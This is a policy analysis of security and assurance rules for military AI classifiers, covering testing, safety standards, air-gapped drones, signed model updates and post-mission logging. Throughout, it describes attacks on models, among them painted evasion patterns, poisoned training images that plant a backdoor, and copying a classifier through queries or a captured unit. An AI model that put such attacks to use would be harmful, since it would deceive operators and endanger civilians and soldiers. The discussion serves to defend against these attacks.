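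The department is also trying to approve some weapons faster. A memo of 28 September on counter-drone systems bars the armed services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Legal reviews should take no more than ten days once the reviewers have the information they need. Commanders also have to weigh the risk of delay, which is fair when enemy drones are already attacking a base. But a new pattern of enemy behaviour can make an old model dangerous even if the model hasn't changed. The department should make clear that such a pattern counts as a material change.

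The directive also relies on the department's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway for the meaning of "robust AI". GAO reported on 14 October that 29 of the pathway's 64 efforts were incomplete as of April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The division responsible had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

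GAO also surveyed officials from ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to estimate a percentage for the whole department, and some were at an early stage. But the directive requires monitoring of weapons, and an official who does not know whether it will happen has probably not budgeted for it.

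### Operational testing

Developmental tests check whether a system meets its specification. In operational tests, military crews use the system in realistic conditions to see whether it helps them do their job. In December 2024 the department issued Manual 5000.101, which covers operational and live fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office is separate from the programmes that buy weapons, approves the test plans for major programmes and any others the office oversees.

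A useful test of the drone would include a red team, a group that plays the enemy. The team might get a week, paint, camouflage netting, and a classifier similar to the drone's to develop patterns against. A crew would then fly the drone over the vehicles without knowing which ones carried patterns. Testers would record the classifier's labels and the operator's decisions separately, since either could be wrong.

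Range time is expensive, so such tests tend to be small. Suppose the classifier correctly labels all 20 tanks that carry one of the red team's patterns. If the trials are independent, the true error rate for that pattern could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. If it labels all of 60 such tanks correctly, the limit falls to about 5%. These limits apply to only one pattern, but testers can try many more in simulation and take the ones that cause the most errors to the range. The directive calls for simulation whenever feasible.

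The organisation of testing may soon change. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare a new command for autonomous warfare. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists a joint task force as the body to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. Combining these jobs would help testers learn quickly what crews need. It could also pressure testers to pass a weapon that their own commander wants to deploy, so DOT&E's independent role would become more important.

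### System safety and military airworthiness

Directive 3000.09 also requires weapon designers to follow MIL-STD-882E, the department's standard for system safety. Engineers list the hazards, rate the worst result of each from negligible to catastrophic, and estimate its likelihood. For software, they cannot rely on probability alone, because past failures do not show how often a new program will go wrong, so the standard requires them to consider how much control the software has. Severity and degree of control together determine a criticality index from 1 to 5, which sets the amount of safety work.

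A wrong label from the drone classifier could kill civilians, so the severity is catastrophic. If the drone could fire by itself and nobody could intervene, the index would be 1, and engineers would have to analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. If the label only informed an operator's decision, the programme could argue for an index of 3, which doesn't require the design and code analyses. Losing the design analysis matters more, because engineers might have used it to ask how the contractor chose the training data, whereas they can learn very little about a network's behaviour from its code.

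MIL-STD-882E covers unintended harm. If an enemy's trick led to a strike on civilians, the people who fired would not have intended that harm, so engineers can include it as a hazard. The standard's example scale calls an accident improbable if its chance is below one in a million, but engineers cannot assign such a probability to a deliberate attack. Planning for a successful attack, as EASA advises, would serve them better than trying to estimate its likelihood.

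Airworthiness is an aircraft's ability to fly safely. The department's handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C, lists airworthiness criteria and ways to meet them. Each armed service uses it to write the certification requirements for a particular aircraft. The drone classifier might receive only light scrutiny in an airworthiness review because it has little effect on flight. The runway camera on a military transport would receive much more because its errors could cause a crash.

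Around 2021, Australia's military aviation regulator, the Defence Aviation Safety Authority, tried to find out through published material and official channels how the American services handle cyberattack in these certifications. It could not determine the approach of the US Air Force or Army, according to its *Cyber Security*. The US Navy combined airworthiness and cybersecurity in one flight clearance, but the regulator lacked the information to confirm that the Navy's risk assessment matched the civil standard, DO-326A.

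### Britain's safety cases

Britain's main document on military AI is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It binds the ministry's organisations and applies to suppliers through contracts. It implements the ministry's five ethical principles for AI, one of which requires AI systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. JSP 936 supplements the ministry's existing safety rules.

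Under Defence Standard 00-056, a contractor must produce a safety case, an argument supported by evidence that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Defence Standard 00-055 adds requirements for software and other programmable parts, and 00-970 covers the airworthiness of military aircraft. The Defence Aviation Safety Authority reports that Britain added cybersecurity to 00-970 by referring to 00-055, and that the civil process in DO-326A is an acceptable way to comply. A military version of the runway camera could therefore reuse much of the airliner's security evidence, but it would still be unclear whether a painted pattern counts as an electronic attack.

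A safety case lets a sceptical reviewer challenge the contractor's claims. If the contractor claims that the drone classifier is safe to use on a battlefield, the reviewer can point out that an enemy may use paint to evade it, and ask for evidence that it would still work. A checklist without an item for evasion would give the reviewer less basis for that challenge. But a safety case depends on people asking good questions about it, and a contractor may write a persuasive argument based on only the attacks it happened to test.

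### The AI Act's military exclusion and the European guideline

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes or uses them. The armed drone's classifier is therefore exempt from the Act's requirements on data poisoning and evasion. If the contractor sold a version to a civilian rescue service for finding stranded vehicles, that version could come under the Act, although the requirements would depend on how it was used.

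National procurement contracts, airworthiness rules and weapons law govern military AI models. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. A lawyer reviewing a drone would want to know whether it can distinguish soldiers from civilians, including when it is under attack. The protocol does not prescribe a test, so two European countries could buy the same drone and demand very different evidence.

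The European Defence Agency, which helps EU members cooperate on military projects, has produced a common guideline without legal force, *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025). Its risk annex lists evasion, poisoning and oracle attacks and describes the damage from each, the properties to measure and some protections.

The agency suggests that developers counter evasion by defining the attacker they expect, training the model on correctly labelled manipulated images, and monitoring it in use. It suggests they counter poisoning by verifying where data came from and removing malicious samples. The agency accepts that each defence works only against particular classes of attack and may reduce performance, so it recommends combining them.

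Some of this advice is poorly suited to the drone. To counter oracle attacks, the agency recommends monitoring the deployed model and updating it more often, but neither helps once an enemy has captured the drone. It also lists gradient masking, which hides a model's gradients from an attacker but gives weak protection against an enemy who works on a substitute model.

The annex sets no pass marks either. The agency warns that loose measures make a system unsafe and strict ones make it inefficient, and it leaves the choice to each project. The annex treats delayed or corrupted network data as a kind of hardware failure, to be handled with backup equipment and extra checks, but does not discuss a drone that has to work for hours after an enemy has jammed its link.

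### NATO and Australia

In 2021, NATO members agreed six principles for the responsible use of AI. One is reliability, under which they test the safety, security and robustness of a system within its defined uses. Their strategy also warns that opponents may try to manipulate or sabotage the alliance's AI. A revised strategy in 2024 called for shared testing arrangements. These political commitments would help an official who wanted to ask an ally for test results, but they do not explain how to test a classifier.

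Australia's guidance is more specific but covers less. The Defence Aviation Safety Authority recommends that designers protect military aircraft from intentional unauthorised electronic interaction, the same class of attack that the civil rules address, and points them to DO-326A. The chapter containing this recommendation does not mention AI. It applies only to crewed aircraft, so it would cover the runway camera on a transport but not the drone.

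Under the civil process in DO-326A, a regulator can accept a risk once it falls below a set level. Australian work health and safety law goes further, requiring people to eliminate risks as far as reasonably practicable and to minimise those they cannot eliminate. If a foreign regulator had accepted a small risk that a painted pattern could mislead the runway camera, and a cheap cross-check against radio guidance would remove that risk, an Australian buyer would have to reconsider the decision and probably fit the cross-check. The buyer would also have to analyse any difference in how and where the aircraft flies, since a camera tested at large European airports might be easier to fool over a remote dirt runway. This approach suits attacks on models quite well, because a buyer can justify a cheap protection without knowing the probability of an attack.

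Five of the documents compare as follows.

| Document | Force | Attacks on a model | Adversarial testing | Pass mark for resisting attack | Loss of link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binding on the US Department of Defense | "Adversarial attacks and spoofing"; supply-chain infiltration and decoys as causes of failure | Required, against opponents who take countermeasures | None | Listed as a cause of failure |
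| MIL-STD-882E | Binding when a directive or contract requires it | None named | Safety testing, with no specific test for attacks | None; its probability scale is for accidents | Left to the hazard analysis |
| European Defence Agency risk annex | Advisory | Evasion, poisoning, oracle attacks | Recommended | None | Network faults only, as hardware failures |
| NATO principles | Political commitment | None named | General testing of security and robustness | None | Not addressed |
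| Australian cyber chapter | Recommended; aircraft with a crew only | None; electronic attack in general | None specific to models | None | Not addressed |

### Can a human operator make up for a model that an enemy can fool?

Officials often respond to worries about military AI by saying that a human is in charge. After Bloomberg reported that new American targeting doctrine foresaw AI that "initiates actions with human monitoring", a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. If so, fooling the classifier may not matter much, because the operator will notice the mistake.

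When an operator checks a classifier's output, an enemy has to fool both the person and the model. This is much harder than fooling the model alone, because people and neural networks tend to make different mistakes. If a yellow square on a tank makes the classifier report a civilian vehicle, an operator will still see a tank. The operator may also have a map, intelligence reports and a view of what the vehicle did ten minutes earlier.

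How much this helps depends on which images the operator checks. Suppose the enemy puts patterns on 100 civilian buses to provoke an attack that would embarrass the other side, and the classifier labels 60 of them as tanks. An operator who checks every supposed tank and catches 90% of the errors would leave 6 buses in danger. A rushed operator who accepts half the labels without looking would miss all 30 errors in that half and 3 of the 30 in the other, leaving 33 buses in danger.

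Suppose the enemy puts patterns on 100 tanks, and the classifier labels 60 of them as civilian vehicles. The operator uses the classifier to avoid looking at thousands of pictures of ordinary traffic, and opens only the images labelled "tank", so even a careful operator misses all 60 errors. A human check before each attack protects civilians from some false alarms, but it does little for the soldiers whom the mislabelled tanks are about to attack.

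Operators may also get worse at checking the AI's output. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that service members need to recognise when delegating a decision to a machine is inappropriate, instead of accepting its output by default. The European Defence Agency warns that people who rely on AI can lose their own skills, and recommends regular practice without it. An operator who has seen the classifier get 94% of ordinary images right has good reason to trust it, and an enemy can exploit that trust. The faster tempo sought in the new doctrine would leave operators less time to question the classifier's output.

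American policy also doesn't guarantee that an operator will be there to check. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the 2012 directive did not require a "human in the loop". The 2023 edition doesn't either. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander might exercise by choosing the area and time of an attack before launch. An operator also cannot see the picture once the enemy jams the drone's link.

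The human check is worth having, but a programme should have to show that it works before using it to justify less testing of the model. Testers could show operators a mixture of ordinary and manipulated images, with realistic time limits and the classifier's labels on the screen, and count the errors that get through. The test should include images that the classifier marked as harmless. In service, the drone could send operators a random sample of those images to check. If the classifier labels 5,000 vehicles a day as civilian and 60 of them are tanks with patterns, a sample of 200 would contain at least one of these tanks on about nine days out of ten.

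## How the guidance separates connected from disconnected systems

Few of the rules treat disconnected systems as a separate class, although a jammed drone or a missile with no radio must work without an operator's checks and without the remote monitoring and software updates that much security guidance relies on. EASA grades AI by how far it takes over from a person, Directive 3000.09 divides weapons by whether an operator selects the target, and the aircraft security rules depend on how severe a successful attack would be. The US military's AI tailoring guide comes a little closer to separating connected from disconnected systems, because it sorts them by the kind of computer that runs the model.

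### Five kinds of host

The Department of Defense describes five deployment cases in the guide and notes that the list is not exhaustive.

| Deployment case | Rules for the host computer | What differs from the other cases |
|---|---|---|
| On-premises hardware, such as a server on a military base | The ordinary Risk Management Framework | Nothing extra |
| Cloud | The department's Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide | Cloud rules replace the ordinary route |
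| Hybrid cloud | Cloud rules, plus an "Enterprise to Public" authorisation, particularly for public clouds | Extra controls for information that is not public |
| Weapon systems, including autonomous vehicles | The Risk Management Framework, the Control Systems Security Requirements Guide and Directive 3000.09 | The department treats the weapon as a control system |
| Edge devices, which are small computers close to where the data originates | Instruction 8510.01's rules on systems and on technology below the level of a system | The device may have its own authorisation or come under a larger system's |

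The model goes through the same Assess Only review in all five cases, and only the rules for the host change. A set of poisoned images would therefore get much the same scrutiny whether the model was going to a cloud server or a missile.

The guide gives its most detailed instructions for the hybrid case. Suppose the contractor that trains the drone classifier wants to store images with a commercial cloud provider. If the provider has approval under FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for cloud services, the department accepts it for public information without repeating the approval work. If the images are not public, the provider must also meet military controls. The requirements depend on how sensitive the information is. The guide does not give comparable detail on what a model should do when its connection fails.

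A cloud model needs a network, but readers can tell little about connectivity from the guide's other categories. An on-premises server, for example, might have no outside connection. The drone fits two of the categories because it is an autonomous vehicle and also carries a small computer next to its camera. The weapons entry cites Directive 3000.09 and the control systems guide, but the edge entry cites neither, so staff would find different references for the same drone and radio link depending on which entry they looked up.

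The guide mentions air-gapping (physically separating a system from all other networks) only once. It suggests air-gapping the computers used for training, and the stated reason is to avoid harming high-performance computing resources. It gives no corresponding advice for a model that is air-gapped in use.

The guide's closest thing to a rule for disconnected systems is an exception to its monitoring requirement. An authorising official may accept the risk of not monitoring an AI system but must justify this in the plan of action and in a formal exception to policy. A missile with no radio would routinely need that exception. The guide doesn't specify what should replace the missing monitoring, so one official might require a full inspection between missions and another only a signature.

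### Weapons as control systems

For weapon systems, the tailoring guide refers staff to a separate document on control systems. The current version is the *Control Systems/Operational Technology Security Requirements Guide*, which DoW (2026), formerly DoD, published on 27 February. Operational technology is equipment that senses or changes something physical, such as a pump controller or a missile's steering. The requirements guide covers weapons as well as power, water, medical and manufacturing systems. Systems already in service have up to a year to comply with the new version.

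The department wants control systems to keep working, even if some secrecy is lost, because an interruption can do physical damage. It cites a NASA research facility where a security patch caused a restart that stopped the monitoring equipment on a large oven. A fire destroyed the spacecraft hardware inside, and nobody noticed for three and a half hours because the restart had also interfered with the alarm. A patch that restarted the drone's computer in flight could be just as harmful, so the guide requires staff to assess each patch before installing it on a working system.

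DoW says that the security controls for an air-gapped control system "differ greatly from a traditional IT network", but its architecture chapter doesn't list the differences. The department plans to publish overlays with controls tailored to particular kinds of control system, including weapons, and these might explain the differences. For now, the minimum is logical separation from the office network, for example on its own virtual network, with a separate physical device making the connection.

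The guide's more general advice suits disconnected systems fairly well. Control systems should not depend entirely on the network, and staff must keep unauthorised removable media away from every part of them. But the drone's ground crew installs new models from an authorised drive, so the rule on removable media would not stop them from installing a model that someone had altered before they copied it.

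The guide also lists unidirectional gateways, which let data through in only one direction, among the ways to protect a system's boundary. With an outward gateway, the drone's ground station could send its logs to an analysis centre, and nobody at the centre could send anything back. An inward gateway would let the station receive new models without leaking mission data, but it would also let a poisoned model through. The architecture chapter does not discuss the choice of direction.

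Each military system must also have an accredited cybersecurity provider to monitor and protect it. The provider can monitor the drone's ground station continuously, but it can monitor the drone only while the link works. Its staff might see a healthy ground station without knowing what the drone's classifier had been doing for the past six hours.

### Zero trust on an isolated network

The AI tailoring guide leaves out zero trust, the practice of checking every network request. However, a July 2025 directive requires the armed services to apply zero trust to all their systems, including operational technology. DoW's *Zero Trust for Operational Technology*, published that November, gives the detailed instructions. It contains 105 activities and outcomes, 84 of which form the minimum level, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Issues Zero Trust OT Guidance*.

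This document has the clearest official statement on isolation in the American guidance. Many control systems have no lasting connection to another network. DoW applies the same activities to them because attackers can still use insiders, temporary connections, removable media and installed software or hardware. The document warns that trusting an air gap can produce "a false sense of security".

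A standalone system cannot do every activity on the list. For example, it may be unable to receive a live feed of threat reports. The assessor can then remove that activity from the system's requirements after recording and reporting the reason. Other activities, such as keeping a record of all its users, need no network. This arrangement is sensible because staff have to consider each activity and cannot dismiss the whole list because the system is offline.

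The activities are designed mainly to counter remote attackers, and according to the guidance, the controls may not be enough once an adversary can touch the equipment. Physical security managers are supposed to deal with that risk using fences, locks and patrols. Those measures protect a pumping station quite well but can't protect a drone that has crashed in enemy territory.

The document covers the electricity supply to a weapon system but not systems inside the weapon, such as those for targeting and firing, so it does not apply to the drone classifier. The department promised separate guidance for weapons, and slides by DoW (2025) confirm the plan. The slides give provisional dates for operational technology, with the minimum level due in fiscal year 2030 and the advanced level in 2033, but no date for weapons. In July 2026, the Department of War's online library listed the operational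 technology document but no equivalent for weapon systems.

Civilian agencies have addressed AI in operational technology more directly. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, its Australian counterpart and several partners published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary guidance for organisations that run critical infrastructure. It advises them to understand the risks of AI, consider whether it suits the task, set up governance, and provide human oversight and a safe way to fail. A safe way to fail matters most when the link is down, because remote operators cannot correct the system.

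### A contractor's alternative

*Adaptive AI Risk & Assurance Framework (AAIRAF) for Cloud and Embedded Systems* (Schleifer, 2025) explicitly separates the two kinds of deployment. It has one section on cloud systems and another on embedded systems, which are computers built into equipment such as weapons, aircraft and medical devices. Schleifer works for the American defence contractor MTSI. The framework has no official force, but anyone may use or adapt it with attribution.

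The embedded section covers several problems that the official guides leave out. Schleifer accepts that isolation reduces some network risks but notes that isolated equipment needs a dependable way to receive updates offline. Limited connectivity makes it harder to notice attacks and apply patches. Small computers may also lack the memory, power or processing speed to run defences alongside the model. Suggested protections include checking software signatures at start-up, storing cryptographic keys in tamper-resistant hardware, making the model hard to reverse engineer and giving a person a reliable way to override it.

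The division is less clear for attacks on the model. Data poisoning is listed as a risk in the cloud section but not in the embedded section, although poisoned images do as much harm to a drone as to a cloud service. A section covering both does, though, recommend tracing the origin of training data. The framework bases continuous authorisation on live data about a model's confidence and errors, which a jammed drone could not send.

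The title page states that AI tools helped to create the document, that a human reviewed and edited it, and that readers should check it for themselves. This warning is justified, because the cloud section's list of protections includes an instruction about standards for embedded systems, which makes no sense there. The framework is a useful source of questions for a drone programme, but an assessor should not accept it as evidence that a control works.

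### Which attacks need a link

The access an attacker needs matters more than whether a system is "cloud" or "embedded", because neither label shows which attacks the system is open to. Some attacks need a live link, while others need only something placed in front of a sensor, physical possession of the hardware, or a chance to interfere with the system before delivery.

| Attack | Access needed | Connected system | Limited-connectivity system | Disconnected system |
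|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a model's behaviour through remote queries | A live link that reaches the model | Possible | Possible while the link works | Blocked |
| Tampering with an update sent over the air | A live link | Possible | Possible while the link works | Blocked |
| Flooding the host computer with network traffic | A live link | Possible | Possible while the link works | Blocked |
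| Misleading the model with a painted pattern | Something in view of the sensor | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Showing the sensor scenes that slow the processor or drain the battery | Something in view of the sensor | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Replacing the model through a maintenance port | Physical access, or an infected laptop or drive | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Reading the weights from the hardware | Physical possession | Possible, for example with a second-hand unit | Possible after a crash or capture | Possible after a crash or capture |
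| Poisoning the training data or planting a backdoor | Access before delivery; a backdoor's trigger must also reach the sensor later | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Disconnection blocks three of the eight attacks. It also makes some others harder, because an attacker who can't reach the drone remotely has to send a person or infect a laptop.

An intermittent link slows an attack but does not stop it. Suppose an enemy has broken into the drone's ground network and can send the classifier ten images a second and read the labels. If copying the classifier's behaviour takes 50,000 images, the enemy needs about 83 minutes over a permanent link. If jamming and radio silence leave only ten minutes of contact per mission, the enemy can send 6,000 images per mission and needs nine missions. If the enemy captures a drone and can run 30 images a second through it on a workbench, the same job takes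 about 28 minutes.

The Department of Defense's tailoring guide lists 23 threats to deployed AI without sorting them by the access an attacker needs. Some, such as stealing information through the model's query interface, need a live connection to the model, while others, such as training a substitute model to practise on, need no contact with the drone at all. The guide gives the same general remedy for all 23: configuration control, identification, cryptography, contingency planning, scanning and monitoring. These measures protect the drone's computer, but even with all of them in place, an enemy could still fool the classifier with paint.

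### Sorting the controls

The guide's Appendix B recommends about 120 controls and control enhancements for deployed systems, and more for development. Two columns show whether each applies to the infrastructure layer or to the model. The table below sorts some of the controls by whether they work without a network, which the appendix does not show. The codes are from NIST's control catalogue.

| Control | Stage where the guide lists it | Use on a disconnected system |
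|---|---|---|
| Central review of logs, AU-6(4) | Development | Needs a network, or someone to collect the logs |
| Centrally managed integrity tools, SI-7(3) | Development | Needs a network; a local check at start-up can do part of the job |
| Automatic software and firmware updates, SI-2(5) | Development and deployment | Needs a network |
| Remote access through managed points, AC-17(3) | Development and deployment | Irrelevant if the system has no remote access |
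| Transfer of logs to alternate storage, AU-4(1) | Development | Works with a removable drive |
| Failing in a known state, SC-24 | Development and deployment | Works, and matters more without an operator |
| Rules for using removable media, MP-7 | Deployment | Works, and matters more because media replace the network |
| Restrictions on ports and input devices, SC-41 | Deployment | Works |
| Encryption of stored information, SC-28(1) | Development and deployment | Works, if the enemy cannot recover the key from the hardware |

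Failing in a known state is probably the most valuable of these for the drone. If the computer found that its model file had changed, it could stop labelling and mark every later image as unchecked. The operator would lose some help but would not receive false labels. This only works for faults the drone can detect, and it can't detect a painted pattern that the classifier mislabels with high confidence.

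Some controls could do harm if a programme copied its office settings. The guide recommends an expiry time for cached authenticators, the stored credentials that let people log in without a network. An expiry of three days might suit an office laptop, but it could lock out a vehicle's crew on the fourth day of a month away from base. A longer expiry would keep the crew working, but it would also give an enemy who captured the vehicle more time to use the credentials. Knowing that the control "applies" doesn't help the programme choose between these risks.

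The deployment tables also have gaps that matter more on a disconnected system. They contain none of the controls for audit logs, although logs may be the only record of what a jammed drone did. They also omit SI-7, the main software integrity control, and resistance to tampering appears only in the design table. A programme would normally get at least some of these controls from its CNSSI 1253 baseline, but a team that used only the deployment tables could leave out the check that shows whether somebody has changed the model.

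The US Navy has already sorted controls in a similar way for another purpose. NAVAIR's *Control Applicability Assessment for Naval Aviation Weapon Systems* recommends controls for naval aircraft and their weapons, so that programme managers don't have to assess every control from scratch. The tailoring guide could adopt the same idea by adding a column for connectivity. It would also help if each programme recorded how long its system can go without contact, what may be plugged into it, and whether an enemy could plausibly recover it.

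### Does an air gap make a model secure?

The best argument for an air gap is that it excludes nearly all potential attackers. A network link can let anyone who finds a flaw in a drone's software attack its computer from any country, at little personal risk. Removing the link stops all of those attackers, including those who know of flaws the defenders have not found. A firewall protects less well because it is also software and may have flaws of its own.

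An air gap also denies attackers feedback. Someone who paints a pattern on a tank can't see how the classifier labels it, so an enemy may paint many tanks with a pattern that doesn't work. Malicious code hidden in a supplier's package can't send the model's weights to the attacker or receive new instructions. Data can enter or leave the system at only a few points, perhaps one drive, one laptop and one port, so defenders can check each one carefully.

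These benefits might be decisive for the runway camera. The most plausible attacker there is probably remote, and separating the camera's computer from the satellite link would remove the easiest route in. The manufacturer would still have to secure the maintenance port and check its training images.

The argument that disconnection protects a drone is much weaker when applied to its AI model, because painted patterns and poisoned training data work whether or not the drone has a radio. Disconnection can also deny an enemy feedback on its attacks, but only until the enemy recovers a working drone and can test as many patterns as it likes.

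Air gaps tend to help least against opposing armies, the attackers that weapons are most likely to face. An army has soldiers near the targets, can collect wreckage, and may have an intelligence service that can reach a supplier, whereas a criminal abroad may be able to attack only through the network.

A programme should count an air gap as a defence only against attacks that need a live link. It could reasonably spend less on update security if the system can't be updated over the air. It should not use the air gap as a reason to reduce checks on training data, tests with painted patterns or protection against capture.

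## Updating and monitoring models that are rarely connected

A new model usually reaches a drone on a drive or a laptop, and data on how the old model behaved comes back the same way. Each transfer can take weeks when the drone operates far from a base, and an attacker can interfere with either. Civil aviation has detailed standards for delivering software to aircraft, and most of them apply equally well to model weights. Public military guidance covers delivery in much less detail.

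### From the training computers to the aircraft

Suppose the runway camera's manufacturer retrains its model to handle a new kind of runway light, and the new version passes its tests. The manufacturer announces the revision to airlines in a service bulletin. Airlines then handle the model much as they would a wheel or a pump, because the FAA treats nearly all installed software as an aircraft part and expects the same records for it.

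The FAA advises airlines and repair stations in an optional circular, *Software Management During Aircraft Maintenance* (2023). The 2022 draft covers how software is received, stored, transferred and loaded, and recommends checking every transfer with digital signatures.

To sign the model, the manufacturer computes a fingerprint of the file, a short number that almost certainly changes if anyone alters even one weight. It combines the fingerprint with a secret key to make the signature. The airline computes the fingerprint again and checks the signature with the matching public key. A certificate from an organisation that both companies trust confirms that the public key belongs to the manufacturer. ATA's *Spec 42* (2020) contains civil aviation's requirements for these keys and certificates. The group responsible for the specification planned to update it in 2026, partly to prepare for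 quantum computers, according to the Aerospace Industries Association.

Two ARINC standards, written by the aviation industry for its own use, cover signing and sending software. Under ARINC 835, *Guidance for Security of Loadable Software Parts Using Digital Signatures* (2025), the supplier signs the software part itself, so the signature stays valid whichever drive or network carries the part. ARINC 827, *Electronic Distribution of Software by Crate (EDS Crate)* (2025), defines a digital container for sending software between companies.

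The Aerospace Industries Association (AIA) explains in *Civil Aviation Software Cybersecurity Recommendations* (2022) that ARINC 827 protects a transfer between two points, whereas ARINC 835 protects the whole journey. The difference matters if an airline unpacks the container on its server and copies the model to a laptop. An airline that relies on a signed container has to keep all the container's contents, including the security file, until just before loading.

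The airline checks the signature when the file arrives. AIA recommends always checking it again just before loading, because a laptop could swap the file after the first check. The FAA's draft calls for safeguards between the two checks, including private or encrypted networks, laptops reserved for aircraft software, and a ban on personal drives. Some airliners can also receive software wirelessly and hold it on an onboard server until a mechanic installs it. AIA's *Software Distribution Security White Paper* (2020) notes that software sent this way can include software for flight-critical components.

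Mechanics often install software with a portable data loader, a device that connects to the aircraft. The ARINC 645-1 standard sets security requirements for loaders, including the ability to check signatures. But a specialist quoted in Aviation Week's *Safety Measures To Secure Field-Loadable Software* warned that most aircraft, unlike the A350, the 787 and newer 777s, cannot identify the connected loader. An attacker could use an older loader that does not check signatures, so the camera's own computer should check them too.

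After loading, the mechanic confirms that the aircraft has the right version and enters the change in its maintenance record. In its draft, the FAA asks for particular care with units that a workshop loads in advance, because a unit may end up in a different aircraft from the one intended. Two aircraft of the same type can also have different approved versions. The FAA recommends repeating the version check periodically, which would also help an airline find a model that someone had replaced without recording the change.

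If a thief steals the manufacturer's signing key, the issuer of the key's certificate adds the certificate to a revocation list, and loaders should refuse any file that depends on it. But a loader at a remote base may have an old list. AIA lets each operator set the list's maximum age. A 7-day limit would make a loader that has been out of contact for 8 days refuse every file, including an urgent correction, while a 90-day limit could give the thief almost three months to use the key.

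The Department of Defense's tailoring guide recommends a secure catalogue for finished models, approval by two people for changes, and a vulnerability scan whenever a programme adds a model to a system. It does not explain how to get a model from the catalogue to a drone that has no network connection. A drone programme could use the civil sequence almost unchanged, with the ground crew's removable drive replacing the airline's laptop.

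### A valid signature on a poisoned model

A signature proves who released a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the training data were clean. If the contractor had unknowingly trained the classifier on the enemy's 200 doctored pictures, the signed file would contain the backdoor, and every later check would still confirm that the drone has the contractor's file.

ARINC lists integrity, authenticity and trustworthiness among the aims of its signature standard. Signatures can establish the first two for a learned component, but trust in the model's behaviour has to come from data checks and testing.

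Signatures could cover more than they do now. The contractor could compute a fingerprint of every training image, add the training code and its settings, and sign the list together with the model. For 400,000 images with 32-byte fingerprints, the list would take up about 13 megabytes. If investigators later found that a supplier had sold doctored images, the programme could use the lists to quickly find every model trained on them. It could also detect images swapped between inspection and training, but not false labels that were already there when the contractor made the list.

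### Going back to an older model

A new model is sometimes worse than the one it replaced. The tailoring guide recommends both keeping previous configurations (control CM-2(3)) and removing previous versions of software (control SI-2(6)). It applies both controls to AI models without explaining how to reconcile them. A programme could satisfy both by archiving the old model at a depot and deleting it from a drone. This works if the drone can fetch the old model within an hour, but a vehicle a month away from its depot would be unable to restore it.

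Keeping one earlier version on board solves that problem but creates a security risk. The old file still has a valid signature, so an attacker with access to the maintenance port could reinstall a version with a known flaw. The drone therefore needs a list of permitted versions as well as a signature check, and the programme should remove a version from the list once somebody finds a serious fault in it.

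The Department of Defense suggests packaging a model in a container with the software it needs, partly because this makes it easier to return to an earlier version. An old model can behave differently with a newer image library, so restoring both together brings back the combination that the testers approved.

### How long a known flaw stays in service

Suppose an army has 60 drones at small outposts, and each visits a depot once every 30 days. On day 0, a patrol finds that the drones' classifier has been labelling tanks marked with yellow squares as civilian vehicles, and reports the error by radio. The contractor takes 6 days to collect pictures and retrain the model. Testers take 14 days to revalidate it, and the security review and approval take 5. The corrected model is ready on day 25.

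Each drone then waits for its next visit to the depot. If the visits are evenly spread, the wait averages 15 days and lasts 30 at most. If the depot can load and check only one drone a day, a queue builds up and the last drone waits 60 days. The table assumes drones keep flying with the old model until their turn.

| Arrangement | Average date of correction | Last drone corrected | Total drone-days with the flaw |
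|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent link, with installation within a day | Day 26 | Day 26 | 1,560 |
| Depot visit every 30 days, no queue | Day 40 | Day 55 | 2,400 |
| Depot visit every 30 days, one drone loaded a day | Day 55 or 56 | Day 85 | 3,330 |

In this example, slow loading adds slightly more exposure (930 drone-days) than the lack of a link (840), and a second loading team may be much cheaper than a new radio. But even with a permanent link, the flaw would stay in service for 26 days, because retraining, testing and approval take 25 days.

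The army can reduce the danger sooner without changing the model. On day 0 it could tell operators to open images labelled "civilian vehicle", or tell crews to switch the classifier off. An airline could tell its pilots not to use the runway camera until mechanics have loaded a correction. The Department of Defense wants programmes to define the conditions for retraining a model before they deploy it. Programmes should also define the conditions for withdrawing a model, so that a commander doesn't have to set them after the first wrong label.

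### Records to read after the mission

A drone can easily store a log of all of its classifier's outputs while it is out of contact. A classifier that processes ten images a second will process 216,000 in six hours. At 200 bytes per entry, a log of the time, position, label and confidence for each image takes up about 43 megabytes. Storing the images as well, at one megabyte each, would take another 216 gigabytes.

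A sensible compromise is for the drone to log every label and keep one image in a hundred, chosen at random. An analyst could check the resulting 2,160 images in three hours, at five seconds each. If the drone kept only the images that the classifier was unsure about, it could miss every tank with a yellow square, because a backdoored model may be very confident in its wrong answer.

The log also needs protection, because it shows where the drone flew and what its owners were looking for. The drone can encrypt entries with a public key while the matching private key stays at the base, so an enemy who recovers the drone cannot read the stored entries. After landing, the crew should copy the log before installing anything, in case the installation erases it. Using separate drives for outgoing logs and incoming software would remove one way for malware to spread.

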